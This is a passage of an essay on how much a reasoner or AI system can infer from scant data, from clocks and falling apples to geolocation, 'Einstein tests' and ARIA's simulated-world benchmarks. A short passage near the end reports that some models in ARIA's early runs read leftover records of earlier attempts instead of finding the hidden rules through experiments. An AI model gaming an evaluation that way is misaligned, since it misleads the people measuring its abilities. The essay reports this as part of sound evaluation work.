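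In the older ClockBench rankings, versions of a model built for longer reasoning often did worse. Qwen 3-VL Instruct scored 39.4 percent, and its "Thinking" version scored 14.4 percent. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 percent, while GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro each scored 11.1 percent. This may be because a model first converts a picture into a limited set of numbers, and later reasoning cannot recover the exact position of the hands if those numbers do not record it. The versions may also differ in other ways, so the scores do not establish this explanation.

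Rare clock designs may cause some of the errors. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* also points out that most watches in advertisements show ten past ten, because sellers think this makes them look attractive. This affects programs that draw clocks. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks. When the request gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures.

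Cazzaniga then asked for the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models in the test got all three clocks right in 34 percent of their pictures when the request gave the times in digits, and in 30 percent when it described the positions of the hands in words. When Cazzaniga added a drawing of a dial as a reference, they got all three right in 75 percent.

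## How much could be inferred from three frames of a falling apple

A photograph of a clock contains the time even if a model can't read it. Some people who expect a lot from superintelligence think that ordinary pictures also contain much of the laws of physics. The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a mix of short story and essay that introduced the falling apple example.

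### The story

The story takes place in a world like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change, one every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change provides one bit. After about a month and a half the changes stop, and people have received 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

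They soon notice that each group of 32 bits closely resembles the next, and that the message starts to repeat approximately after 512 groups, which suggests a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. Years later, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to a simple rule.

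A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the movements speed up and slow down, so people have to make major revisions to their theories. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect, so they have worked out much of another universe's physics from a few still pictures.

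Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's mechanics. It might think of general relativity from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

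The story illustrates this claim but is not evidence for it, because Yudkowsky decided what the grids would show and which theory would succeed. The people in it also know a lot of mathematics and have ten years to study each picture. They rely on more than thought, too, because once they can communicate with the aliens, they read the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had", and get alien laboratories to make things for them.

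### The limits Yudkowsky accepts

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. The first part of it is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that a bit is 1 with probability p, and that each of our hypotheses predicts it definitely. If it is 1, we eliminate the hypotheses that predicted 0, which had a total probability of 1 − p. If it is 0, we eliminate a probability of p. The average is

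p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half. A surprising bit can eliminate far more. If only one hypothesis in a thousand predicted a 1 and a 1 arrives, the other 999 are gone. But this happens so rarely that such a bit eliminates only 0.2 percent on average.

Yudkowsky also accepts that a redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. The last point also applies to the sealed box with no clock, so he does not hold the no-input claim.

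He had argued for this a few months earlier in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (February 27, 2008): "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it." Suppose a device could reliably guess the speeds of the molecules in warm water without measuring them. It could then let the fast ones through a tiny door, separating the water into hot and cold, and run an engine on the temperature difference. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out. The argument does not cover logical truths.

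In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky said that an accurate belief requires a combination of good priors and strong evidence. A prior is the probability we give a hypothesis before the evidence arrives. The better the prior, the less evidence we need, so his claim about the apple depends heavily on what laws of nature the superintelligence expects before it sees anything.

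He mainly objects that people who hear that there is a limit assume it must be close to what humans achieve. He points out that a supernova's power is also limited, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from one.

### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures the limit by Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction that the data processing inequality also covers. The method works as follows:

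1. List every computer program that could have produced the data so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits.
3. To predict the next bit, add up the weights of the programs that would produce a 1 and compare the total with that for 0.
4. When the bit arrives, discard the programs that got it wrong.

The lecture slides *Universal Learning* trace this to two old principles. Epicurus held that we should keep every explanation that fits the observations, while Ockham's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps every explanation that fits but gives simpler ones more weight.

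The weights determine how much evidence a complicated theory needs. If one theory takes 20 bits more to write down than another, its weight starts out about a million times smaller. It can catch up by correctly predicting 20 bits that the simpler theory treats as random. But if both theories predict the same data, their relative weights stay the same no matter how much data we collect.

No real computer could carry out this method. About 10³⁰ programs are 100 bits long, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years, and each extra bit doubles the time. Some programs also run forever without producing any more output, and no general procedure can identify all of them. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) introduces the method as a proposed answer to how we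 could solve machine learning with infinite computation. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to using its data this efficiently.

The claim about the apple also looks rather strange when applied to Solomonoff induction, which gives some weight to every computable theory before it receives any data. Those theories include a computable version of general relativity, which is therefore under consideration before the first frame. The claim is only interesting for a reasoner with limited computing power, which has to choose which theories to examine. For such a reasoner, we can ask whether three frames would lead it to examine general relativity.

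### What three frames contain

Suppose the apple falls with a constant acceleration g, and the time between frames is Δt. If its speed at the first frame is v, it falls vΔt + ½gΔt² before the second frame and vΔt + (3/2)gΔt² between the second and the third. The difference between these two distances is gΔt². For a webcam that takes 30 frames a second, this is

9.8 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 metres,

or about 1.1 centimetres. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the apple moves 11 pixels further in the second interval than in the first, which is easy to see.

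Estimating the apple's acceleration takes at least three frames, because two give only one distance and can't separate the acceleration from the initial speed. But three frames can't show that the acceleration is constant, since some constant acceleration fits any three positions on a line. Testing that would take a fourth frame.

The pictures also show distances only in pixels and don't record the time between frames. A camera on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, would record the same 11 pixels if it took about 12 frames a second. So would a camera on Earth taking 42 frames a second of a scene half the size. If the apple's initial speed in pixels per frame were also the same, all three sets of positions would be identical. A superintelligence that knew neither the frame interval nor the scale could not work out g from the pictures, for the same reason that Lundelius's machines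 could not distinguish a slow message from a wrong clock.

But with stored knowledge, the falling apple works as a clock, like the candle. Someone who knows that g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and that the apple is about 7 centimetres wide, can use the apple's width to convert pixels to centimetres. The interval between frames is then √(0.011/9.8), or about a thirtieth of a second. If the real apple is 20 percent larger or smaller than assumed, the result will be off by about 10 percent.

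### Many theories fit the frames

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's claim in 2023. He grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple rotates slightly, for example, the points near its centre shift more than those at its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. But each further frame adds less, and frame 2,001 probably shows nothing new. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more than a cheap one.

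The frames fit many different accounts of why the apple speeds up. Several of those below come from titotal's essay:

| Account | Why the apple speeds up | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic law | Things accelerate downwards unless something stops them | Drop things in other places |
| Spaceship | The camera and floor are accelerating upwards | Look outside |
| Hidden property | The ground attracts something in the apple, like a charge | Drop different materials |
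| Newton's gravity | The apple and a huge mass out of view attract each other | Measure the attraction between objects at several distances |
| General relativity | A huge mass out of view curves space and time | Measure planetary orbits and starlight very precisely |

Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. A reasoner who prefers simple explanations would therefore have good reason to rank one of the others first.

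Newton's theory also says that any two apples attract each other, but the effect is far too small to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm²/r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing this by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. This is more than ten times titotal's figure of 2 × 10⁻¹², probably because he left out the division. In empty space the apples would collide after about 1.2 days instead of the five he gives.

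The correction does not help the superintelligence. In the fifteenth of a second between the first and third frames, each apple would move towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between them. Even a vast number of videos might not solve the problem, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which could push them together in a way that looks like attraction.

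The evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is just as hard to see. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory fails to explain 43 arcseconds of that rotation per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives 38, which was the astronomer Le Verrier's original estimate.) The other classic test is the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun. For an apple that falls 2 centimetres, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly a hundredth of a nanometre. Even a camera that could detect this difference would not show which theory is right, because a slightly different value of g would have the same effect.

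Scientists overcome such problems by isolating one variable at a time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory using a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out air currents. titotal argues that nobody could run this kind of experiment by accident, so a webcam is very unlikely to record one. The bent grass doesn't help either, because its shape depends on its weight and the stiffness of its cells, which the picture doesn't show.

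titotal's essay includes a picture of an apple and another of grass, and invites the reader to work out how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. He then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have deduced something that played no part in making the pictures.

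### Replies to titotal

titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely. Several readers on the discussion site LessWrong, where he also posted the essay, objected that considering a hypothesis is much weaker than believing it. This is a fair reading of Yudkowsky's words, and most of titotal's evidence does not count against it. The tiny effects in Mercury's orbit show why nobody could confirm general relativity from an apple, but people can think of a theory before they can confirm it.

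Ordinary falling even hints at general relativity. Objects of different masses fall at the same rate, as they would appear to inside an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein took this equivalence as his starting point for the theory. A reasoner that had already explored the mathematics of curved spaces might notice the same equivalence, but it would need to see at least two different objects fall, and Yudkowsky's example has only one.

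Readers also disagreed about which theory is simpler. One argued that Einstein's equations are very short for someone who already knows the mathematics, and that a theory isn't complicated just because it is hard to calculate with. titotal replied that general relativity was a natural step for Einstein because he already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, neither of which can be learned from three pictures.

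Other readers thought titotal had underestimated how much information the pictures contain. A real photograph has shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend light, and a superintelligence could use all of them. titotal answered that a webcam records only three colour values for each pixel, which is too little to reconstruct the spectrum of the light. This is a good answer about the spectrum, but the shadows would still show something about where the light comes from.

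In reply, one reader guessed that a program for general relativity or quantum theory would take less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. On this view, the frames contain more than enough data to identify the right laws.

But a program that reproduces the frames must describe more than the laws. It also needs a camera, a light source, the apple's skin and the planet. Another reader pointed out that this description would be far longer than the laws. Solomonoff induction counts the program's whole length, so it might favor a program with the wrong laws and a shorter way of getting from them to the pixels. The first reader thought a megabyte might be enough for everything besides the laws, but neither reader had a calculation to support their view.

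I think this comparison mostly counts the wrong bits. Recording the apple's height to the nearest of 480 rows takes about 9 bits per frame, or 27 for all three. All the theories in the table can predict the same three heights, so these bits can't distinguish between them. Most of the other 22 million bits describe this particular apple and its lighting. They could still contain some evidence about physics, because apples as we know them depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum theory. The real disagreement is about how much evidence they contain, and nobody in the discussion worked that out.

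*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, goes further. Even assuming that the pictures contain enough information to determine the theory of gravity, he doubts that any superintelligence could extract it. He argues that every inference has to build on earlier ones, and that a system that starts with no knowledge must work through all of them. If it skips some because its design favours the right answers, then the design contains knowledge that came from somewhere else. He thinks a superintelligence without any knowledge is mathematically impossible.

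The point about design is good, and it agrees with what Yudkowsky told Horgan about priors. But the essay doesn't prove the impossibility, and it concedes that the number of steps needed to discover gravity might be quite small. Solomonoff induction, though nobody can run it, is a well-defined reasoner that starts with almost no knowledge beyond a preference for short programs.

### Decoding contests

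In June 2022, a LessWrong user set up a contest to test a small part of Yudkowsky's story. Participants received a file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and had two weeks to figure out how somebody had produced it. They could work together.

Participants noticed that the bytes had a pattern that repeated every eight places. Computers commonly store a decimal number in eight bytes, so they read the file this way and got a list of 2,095 numbers, all between −4 and 4.2. They saw that many numbers were half of an earlier one, and that others came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. After two days, one participant posted a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

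The program starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and reads through it while adding numbers to the end. If the next two numbers, a and b, both lie between −2 and 2, it adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves on two places. Otherwise it adds half of a and moves on one place. The first new numbers are 0.65 and 1.05, followed by 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

The organiser took this as evidence for the power of intelligence but thought the contest was a little too easy. The file used a standard number format and contained every step of the process, whereas a scientist usually gets a few noisy measurements of something much larger. Participants also already knew the format, which real aliens would not.

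A harder sequel, *Challenge*, soon followed. The program behind it was about as short as the solution to the first contest and used only whole numbers, but it took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author said he would be shocked if anyone solved it and that part of the point was to show that "induction of fairly simple programs is super hard for humans in general". Nobody had posted a solution under it by May 2024. This is weak evidence that people can't find the program, since many had already used up their enthusiasm on the first contest.

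The two contests suggest that the length of a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to discover. In the first file, each new number depends on at most two earlier ones, so participants could find the rule piece by piece. If a long calculation separates the rule from the data, that may not be possible. The laws of physics may be short, but whether someone could work them out from a video depends on how directly the video shows their effects.

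In another contest, a sceptic of Yudkowsky's story disguised a photograph of a piece of the metal bismuth as an alien transmission. A participant recovered the picture and worked out most of the encoding, including the random noise the sceptic had added. But he said that his best description of the file would contain no useful model of the metal.

The same sceptic gave a simpler example of what a file can leave out. Suppose a file contains pressure readings from a machine. A good analyst may discover that each reading takes four bytes, but there may be nothing in the file to show whether the readings are in kilopascals or pounds per square inch. To find out, the analyst would have to test the machine or know something about who built it.

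The largest of these exercises began in May 2023, when a spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a simulated alien message to Earth for an art project called A Sign in Space. According to the European Space Agency's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the raw radio signal. Decoding it took about a year. Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter, found that it showed five amino acids, drawn as clusters of white dots.

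They had the advantage of sharing a planet and a knowledge of chemistry with the sender. Even so, ESA's *To Mars and back* quotes Daniela de Paulis, the artist behind the project, as saying that it was now time to interpret the message.

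## What AI systems have inferred from limited evidence

The people who solved the decoding contests could not have seen the answers beforehand. This is harder to confirm for an AI system, because a model trained on much of the internet may be reproducing an answer from its training data when it appears to have worked it out.

### Locating photographs

In spring 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper showed o3, then OpenAI's latest model, a photograph of a beach. The model correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some readers suspected the model had cheated, for example by reading location data stored in the file.

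The blogger Scott Alexander then ran his own trials, which he describes in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* on Astral Codex Ten. He used one picture from Google Street View and several old photographs of his own that were not online. He re-saved screenshots of them to remove any hidden data, and mirrored them to make them harder to match with Street View.

| Photograph | True location | o3's first guess |
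|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Right, to within 8 km |
| College dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi |
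| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. If every place were equally likely, narrowing a location to a circle with a radius of 8 kilometres would take about 19.5 bits of information. A photograph contains millions of bits, but only some of them depend on the location, and a model can use those only if it has learned how they depend on it. In the Nepal picture, the rocks provided the cues, and o3 interpreted them using its stored knowledge of geography. It may also have helped that many trekkers take photographs in that area.

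The instructions that Piper wrote for o3, which Alexander reused, include a way to estimate latitude from a shadow. A post one metre high with a shadow one metre long means that the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. If θ is this angle, then at noon in the northern hemisphere, outside the tropics,

latitude = 90° − θ + solar declination,

where the declination depends on the date and ranges from −23.4° in December to +23.4° in June. In late March this gives 45° north. In late June, the same shadow would put the post at 68°, in northern Norway, and in late December at about 22°, near the latitude of Mecca. At any other hour the sun is lower than at noon, so the formula gives a latitude too far north. The picture contains information about place and time together, and a system that knows neither cannot separate them.

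Most of o3's misses were probably due to a lack of evidence. Similar lawns grow in many places, and when Alexander looked up the street in Richfield, it looked very much like his old neighbourhood. For the river photograph, the Mekong was only o3's fourth guess, because dams had recently made its lower reaches less brown. When Alexander added that the photograph was from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong to first place, though it put the exact spot more than a thousand miles away.

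Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* describes a reader's test in which o3 identified the country of a French town square from details such as the makes of the cars. But o3 struggled with a shop name that appeared twice, with different letters hidden each time. A person would have combined the two at once, so this failure came from weak reasoning rather than a lack of evidence.

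Alexander relates his trials to the argument that people may call something impossible only because they are not intelligent enough to see how to do it. A chimpanzee in a tree, for example, may feel safe from humans because it cannot imagine a ladder or a helicopter. Sceptics reply that humans can imagine things they cannot build, such as starships, so a superintelligence might do little that we had never conceived of. Alexander felt like the chimpanzee when he watched o3, but he was somewhat reassured that it seemed to use cues people can understand, such as vegetation and the colour of the sky.

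I think the trials support only part of the argument. Most people would have said that nobody could locate the picture of the rocks or the picture of the lawn. They would have been wrong about the rocks, but o3 failed to locate the lawn, so our sense of what is impossible doesn't reliably tell us what can or can't be done.

A skilled person can also come close to o3. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, narrowly lost to it over five rounds of the game, in which players locate Street View pictures. Willison (2025) reports that Patterson also put false coordinates into some of the picture files. In one case o3 detected that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok, while the scene looked like the coffee-growing region of the Andes. Alexander doubts that the match shows much about the best possible performance, since about half the pictures had signs with place names.

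Newer models are not always better at working out where a photograph was taken. Goedecke found in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* that whatever made o3 good at the task had not carried over to later models. He used public-domain photographs, which the models may have seen in training, but he thinks they would have done better if they had known the locations. If later models reason better in general, the skill must also depend on something besides reasoning, such as what a model has learned about landscapes.

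### Discovering physics from old texts

To discover a theory, a system has to come up with it rather than choose among known options, as it does when locating a photograph. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this ability. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), the test is to give an AI all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade.

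The test is easier than it sounds, because Einstein published his starting point, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, in 1907. A model trained on texts up to 1911 would have access to this idea, so it would mainly have to find the mathematics. A cutoff of 1906 would also test whether it could come up with the idea.

*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes a test that developers could not prepare for. They would first submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough and give the system everything known before it, but nothing later.

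Keeping later knowledge out is the main difficulty. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead removes the technical terms from known discoveries and presents them as puzzles, but a model might still recognise a puzzle from its structure.

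Other researchers train new models on old texts. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text. Its makers avoided converting scanned pages to text with modern AI tools, which can insert present-day facts. Willison notes that they discuss Hassabis's question in their report. Talkie could not be used for the 1911 test because its texts run to about 1930 and include years of writing about general relativity.

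*Introducing talkie* describes a different test of learning from very little. Researchers showed models with no knowledge of digital computers a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models produced some correct programs but did far worse than models that had learned from the web. They depended on the examples for the rules of Python, which no old book contains.

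*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes how to check whether text from after a model's cutoff leaked into its training data. One check uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. A second measures the probability the model assigns to descriptions of the events. For the historical models, this probability fell around the cutoff, as it should. But both checks might miss a stray passage from a later physics textbook, which could invalidate a test of whether the model can discover relativity.

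### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla has tried a small version of such an experiment with GPT-1900. The model has about 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens of old text, and then from physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla then trained to reason about observations that contradict the physics of its time. He used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for better answers.

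One of these observations is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Ultraviolet light can do this even when faint, while red light may fail however bright it is, which is strange if light is simply a wave. Others concern radioactive decay and the radiation from hot objects. The model has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain these observations.

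This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, though he names a later version, v11, as the best. The score is weak evidence that the model can discover physics. Hla reports the highest score from training, which luck may have raised. The model was also given the puzzling observations, whereas a scientist has to notice which observations matter. And if the rewards favoured explanations that agree with modern physics, the model got some information about the answer from them.

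Later knowledge may also have entered the training data by accident. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that his standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data". Even one token in 10,000 would amount to 2.2 million tokens, or more than a dozen books. Hla therefore trained another series of models without the post-1900 data and filtered the physics texts for anachronisms.

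A failure by GPT-1900 would be weak evidence about stronger systems, because it is a small model with little training data. Talkie learned from nearly twelve times as much text. Text from before 1900 is also limited, so developers cannot make such a model as capable as a modern one just by adding more.

### Whether a model could have had Einstein's idea

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models could not have invented general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of inference, which we can illustrate with a church bell that strikes once at one o'clock, twice at two o'clock, and so on. If we know this rule and that it is three o'clock, we can deduce that the bell will strike three times. If we hear the bell at many known times, we can infer the rule, which is induction. If we know the rule and hear three strokes, we can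 infer that it is three o'clock, which is abduction.

The last kind is abduction, or inferring an explanation for what we observe. It also includes inventing a new rule when no known rule explains the observation. Zahavy argues that Einstein needed this kind of abduction:

1. Induction could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted almost all the data. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan.
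2. Deduction could not have led to it either, because a theory's basic assumptions are where deduction starts.
3. Einstein found his assumptions by imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof and feeling no gravity.
4. Language models work only with words and have no such experience to draw on, so they cannot do this.

Zahavy grants that a model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. He thinks that to invent new explanations, they will need simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift.

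The first step understates the evidence that Einstein had. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass on which gravity acts. Newton's theory assumed this equality but left it as an unexplained coincidence. Newton's gravity also acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity. Zahavy himself thinks that an AI could find such contradictions in the scientific literature.

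He also argues that a system that learns by reducing its errors has no reason to replace a theory that makes almost none. This is true of a program that only fits equations to measurements, but a language model learns by reducing its errors in predicting text, and after training it can work on a problem without an error to correct. The fourth step is also uncertain, since Einstein could describe the falling man in words.

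Part of the history supports those who expect more from better reasoning. By 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found nearly the right equations for general relativity but rejected them, because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not give Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to reach the correct theory, but he did not need new measurements to find the mistake. A better reasoner could therefore have finished the theory earlier from the same evidence.

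Commenting on Zahavy's paper, the writer Ian Leslie emphasises the convictions of great scientists. Michael Faraday believed that God had created an orderly nature, so he expected separate forces to have an underlying unity. Such a conviction works like a prior, and a machine could have one too. But priors can mislead, as when confidence in Newton led astronomers to look for Vulcan.

Evidence may also fit several theories, as the frames of the falling apple did. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether become shorter, which would cancel the expected signal. Einstein later explained the result with special relativity.

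Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, partly agree with Zahavy. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and give AI examples of the first two but put a question mark beside the third. They think AI systems mainly lack the ability to ask the right questions and invent guiding principles. But they also note that developers have recently preferred systems that predict well to systems that look for theories. The lack of AI examples in the third category may therefore reflect what people have built more than what is possible.

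AI systems have done better where there was more data. WAM's *NYU Abu Dhabi study shows AI can rediscover fundamental physics laws* (2026) reports that fairly simple AI methods found the organising principles behind dozens of particles in experimental data from the 1950s and 1960s, without the mathematical tools physicists used at the time. However, the researchers already knew that the data contained a pattern, which the original physicists had to discover for themselves.

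More recently, in November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports mixed reactions. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Leaked knowledge is much less of a worry here because nobody had already found the theory, but nobody yet knows whether the proposal is right, and a physicist was directing the work.

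### Failures that were not failures

We have to check that a model really failed before we conclude anything from the failure. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes how physicists from Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained physics errors by the model. The others were marked wrong because of problems such as ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers.

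On one test, a leading model's score rose from about 32 percent to 94.4 percent after the researchers removed the flawed questions. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the second covers only the remaining 54 problems and counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. Even so, the first score was a very poor measure of the model's reasoning.

An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, and some of its answers led the experts to find mistakes in their own. These problems were well defined. The physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current models still lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth investigating.

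### Experiments in invented worlds

Testing an AI system on made-up laws of nature is one way to rule out remembered answers. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, describes such a test in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds with about five hidden rules each, all unlike those on Earth, and has not published the rules, to keep them out of training data.

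ARIA's program, Albert, lets a language model investigate a world for up to 24 hours. The model first explores with three to six simulated instruments. It then proposes several hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment and starts again, until it decides that it has found all the rules. ARIA reported these results for two of the newest models:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
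| Causal relationships | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

If every world had five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. The scoring was generous, because ARIA's scores used only the best of three runs in each world and included no penalty for wrong rules. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a world in one run has a 66 percent chance of solving it at least once in three. Even so, the models found a good number of rules that they could not have read anywhere, which is evidence that they can do more than repeat what they have learned.

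The worlds are completely observable, so any model could obtain the evidence by running the right experiments. The reason Gemini found fewer chemistry rules than GPT-5.5 is less clear. Both had the same instruments, but each chose its own experiments, so they collected different evidence. Gemini may have chosen worse experiments or inferred too little from good ones. Giving it GPT-5.5's records would help distinguish these explanations.

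Some of the rules in ecology, genetics and physics were not found by any model ARIA tested. This shows a limit of those models, but a better reasoner with the same instruments might still find the rules. Scores had risen considerably in the six months before ARIA published them.

A second test, Alloy, comes closer to measuring how far reasoning can replace data. The model has to mix 40 base compounds into a material of the highest possible quality, and each experiment lowers its score. The compounds interact in unexpected ways and form 780 pairs alone, so testing every combination would lower the score too much. A model does well if it learns enough from a few mixtures to choose the next ones wisely.

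ARIA ran each version 50 times. In some versions, the model could write its own programs or save general advice for later runs. These abilities helped surprisingly little overall. Some models wrote useful programs for choosing the next mixture, while others got stuck in long attempts to fix their code.

In early runs in ARIA's invented worlds, the records of previous attempts were sometimes visible, and some models tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules. These records were not intended as input, but they contained the information the models needed. ARIA now isolates the runs from one another, so a model has to find the rules through its own experiments.

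## Whether a mind without senses could think about the world at all

A language model can explain what noon is without knowing whether it is noon now. An alarm clock doesn't need to understand anything to ring at noon. Knowing a particular fact is therefore different from understanding the words that express it, and a missing sense might prevent either.

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that words and thoughts need grounding, a link to the things they stand for, and that the senses must provide this link. If they are right, a system without senses could not even wonder whether it is noon or whether a tomato is red. More intelligence would only make it better at rearranging symbols that meant nothing to it.

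### Ideas with and without experience

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in the air. Something covers his eyes, he feels no breeze, and his limbs do not touch one another. Avicenna thought this man would be sure of his own existence but not of his limbs or anything outside him. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, explains that Avicenna is commonly read as arguing that the self is distinct from the body. The case also suggests that someone can think without sensing anything. But the floating man still has the capacity to see and feel, and he might notice his heartbeat or the position of his arms.

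John Locke held that all our ideas come from experience, either from sensing outside things or from observing the mind's own activity, which he called reflection. On this view, the floating man could get the idea of himself from reflection, but not the idea of red. David Hume similarly held that every simple idea first comes from an impression, something we have perceived or felt. We can combine simple ideas into new ones, such as a golden mountain, but we cannot invent the simple ones. As an exception, Hume allowed that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade, because the neighbouring shades show where it belongs.

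Rationalists hold that some knowledge comes from reason alone. Plato thought that we could think about the forms, the perfect patterns of things, before we had bodies, and Descartes thought that the pure intellect works independently of the senses. Their best examples of such knowledge come from mathematics, but mathematics alone is not enough to work out what time it is.

The dispute was mostly about human beings. Thomas Aquinas, who held that human thought depends on the senses, also believed that angels think without them. So even if every human idea comes from experience, a very different kind of mind might not need experience.

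### A mind that has never sensed anything

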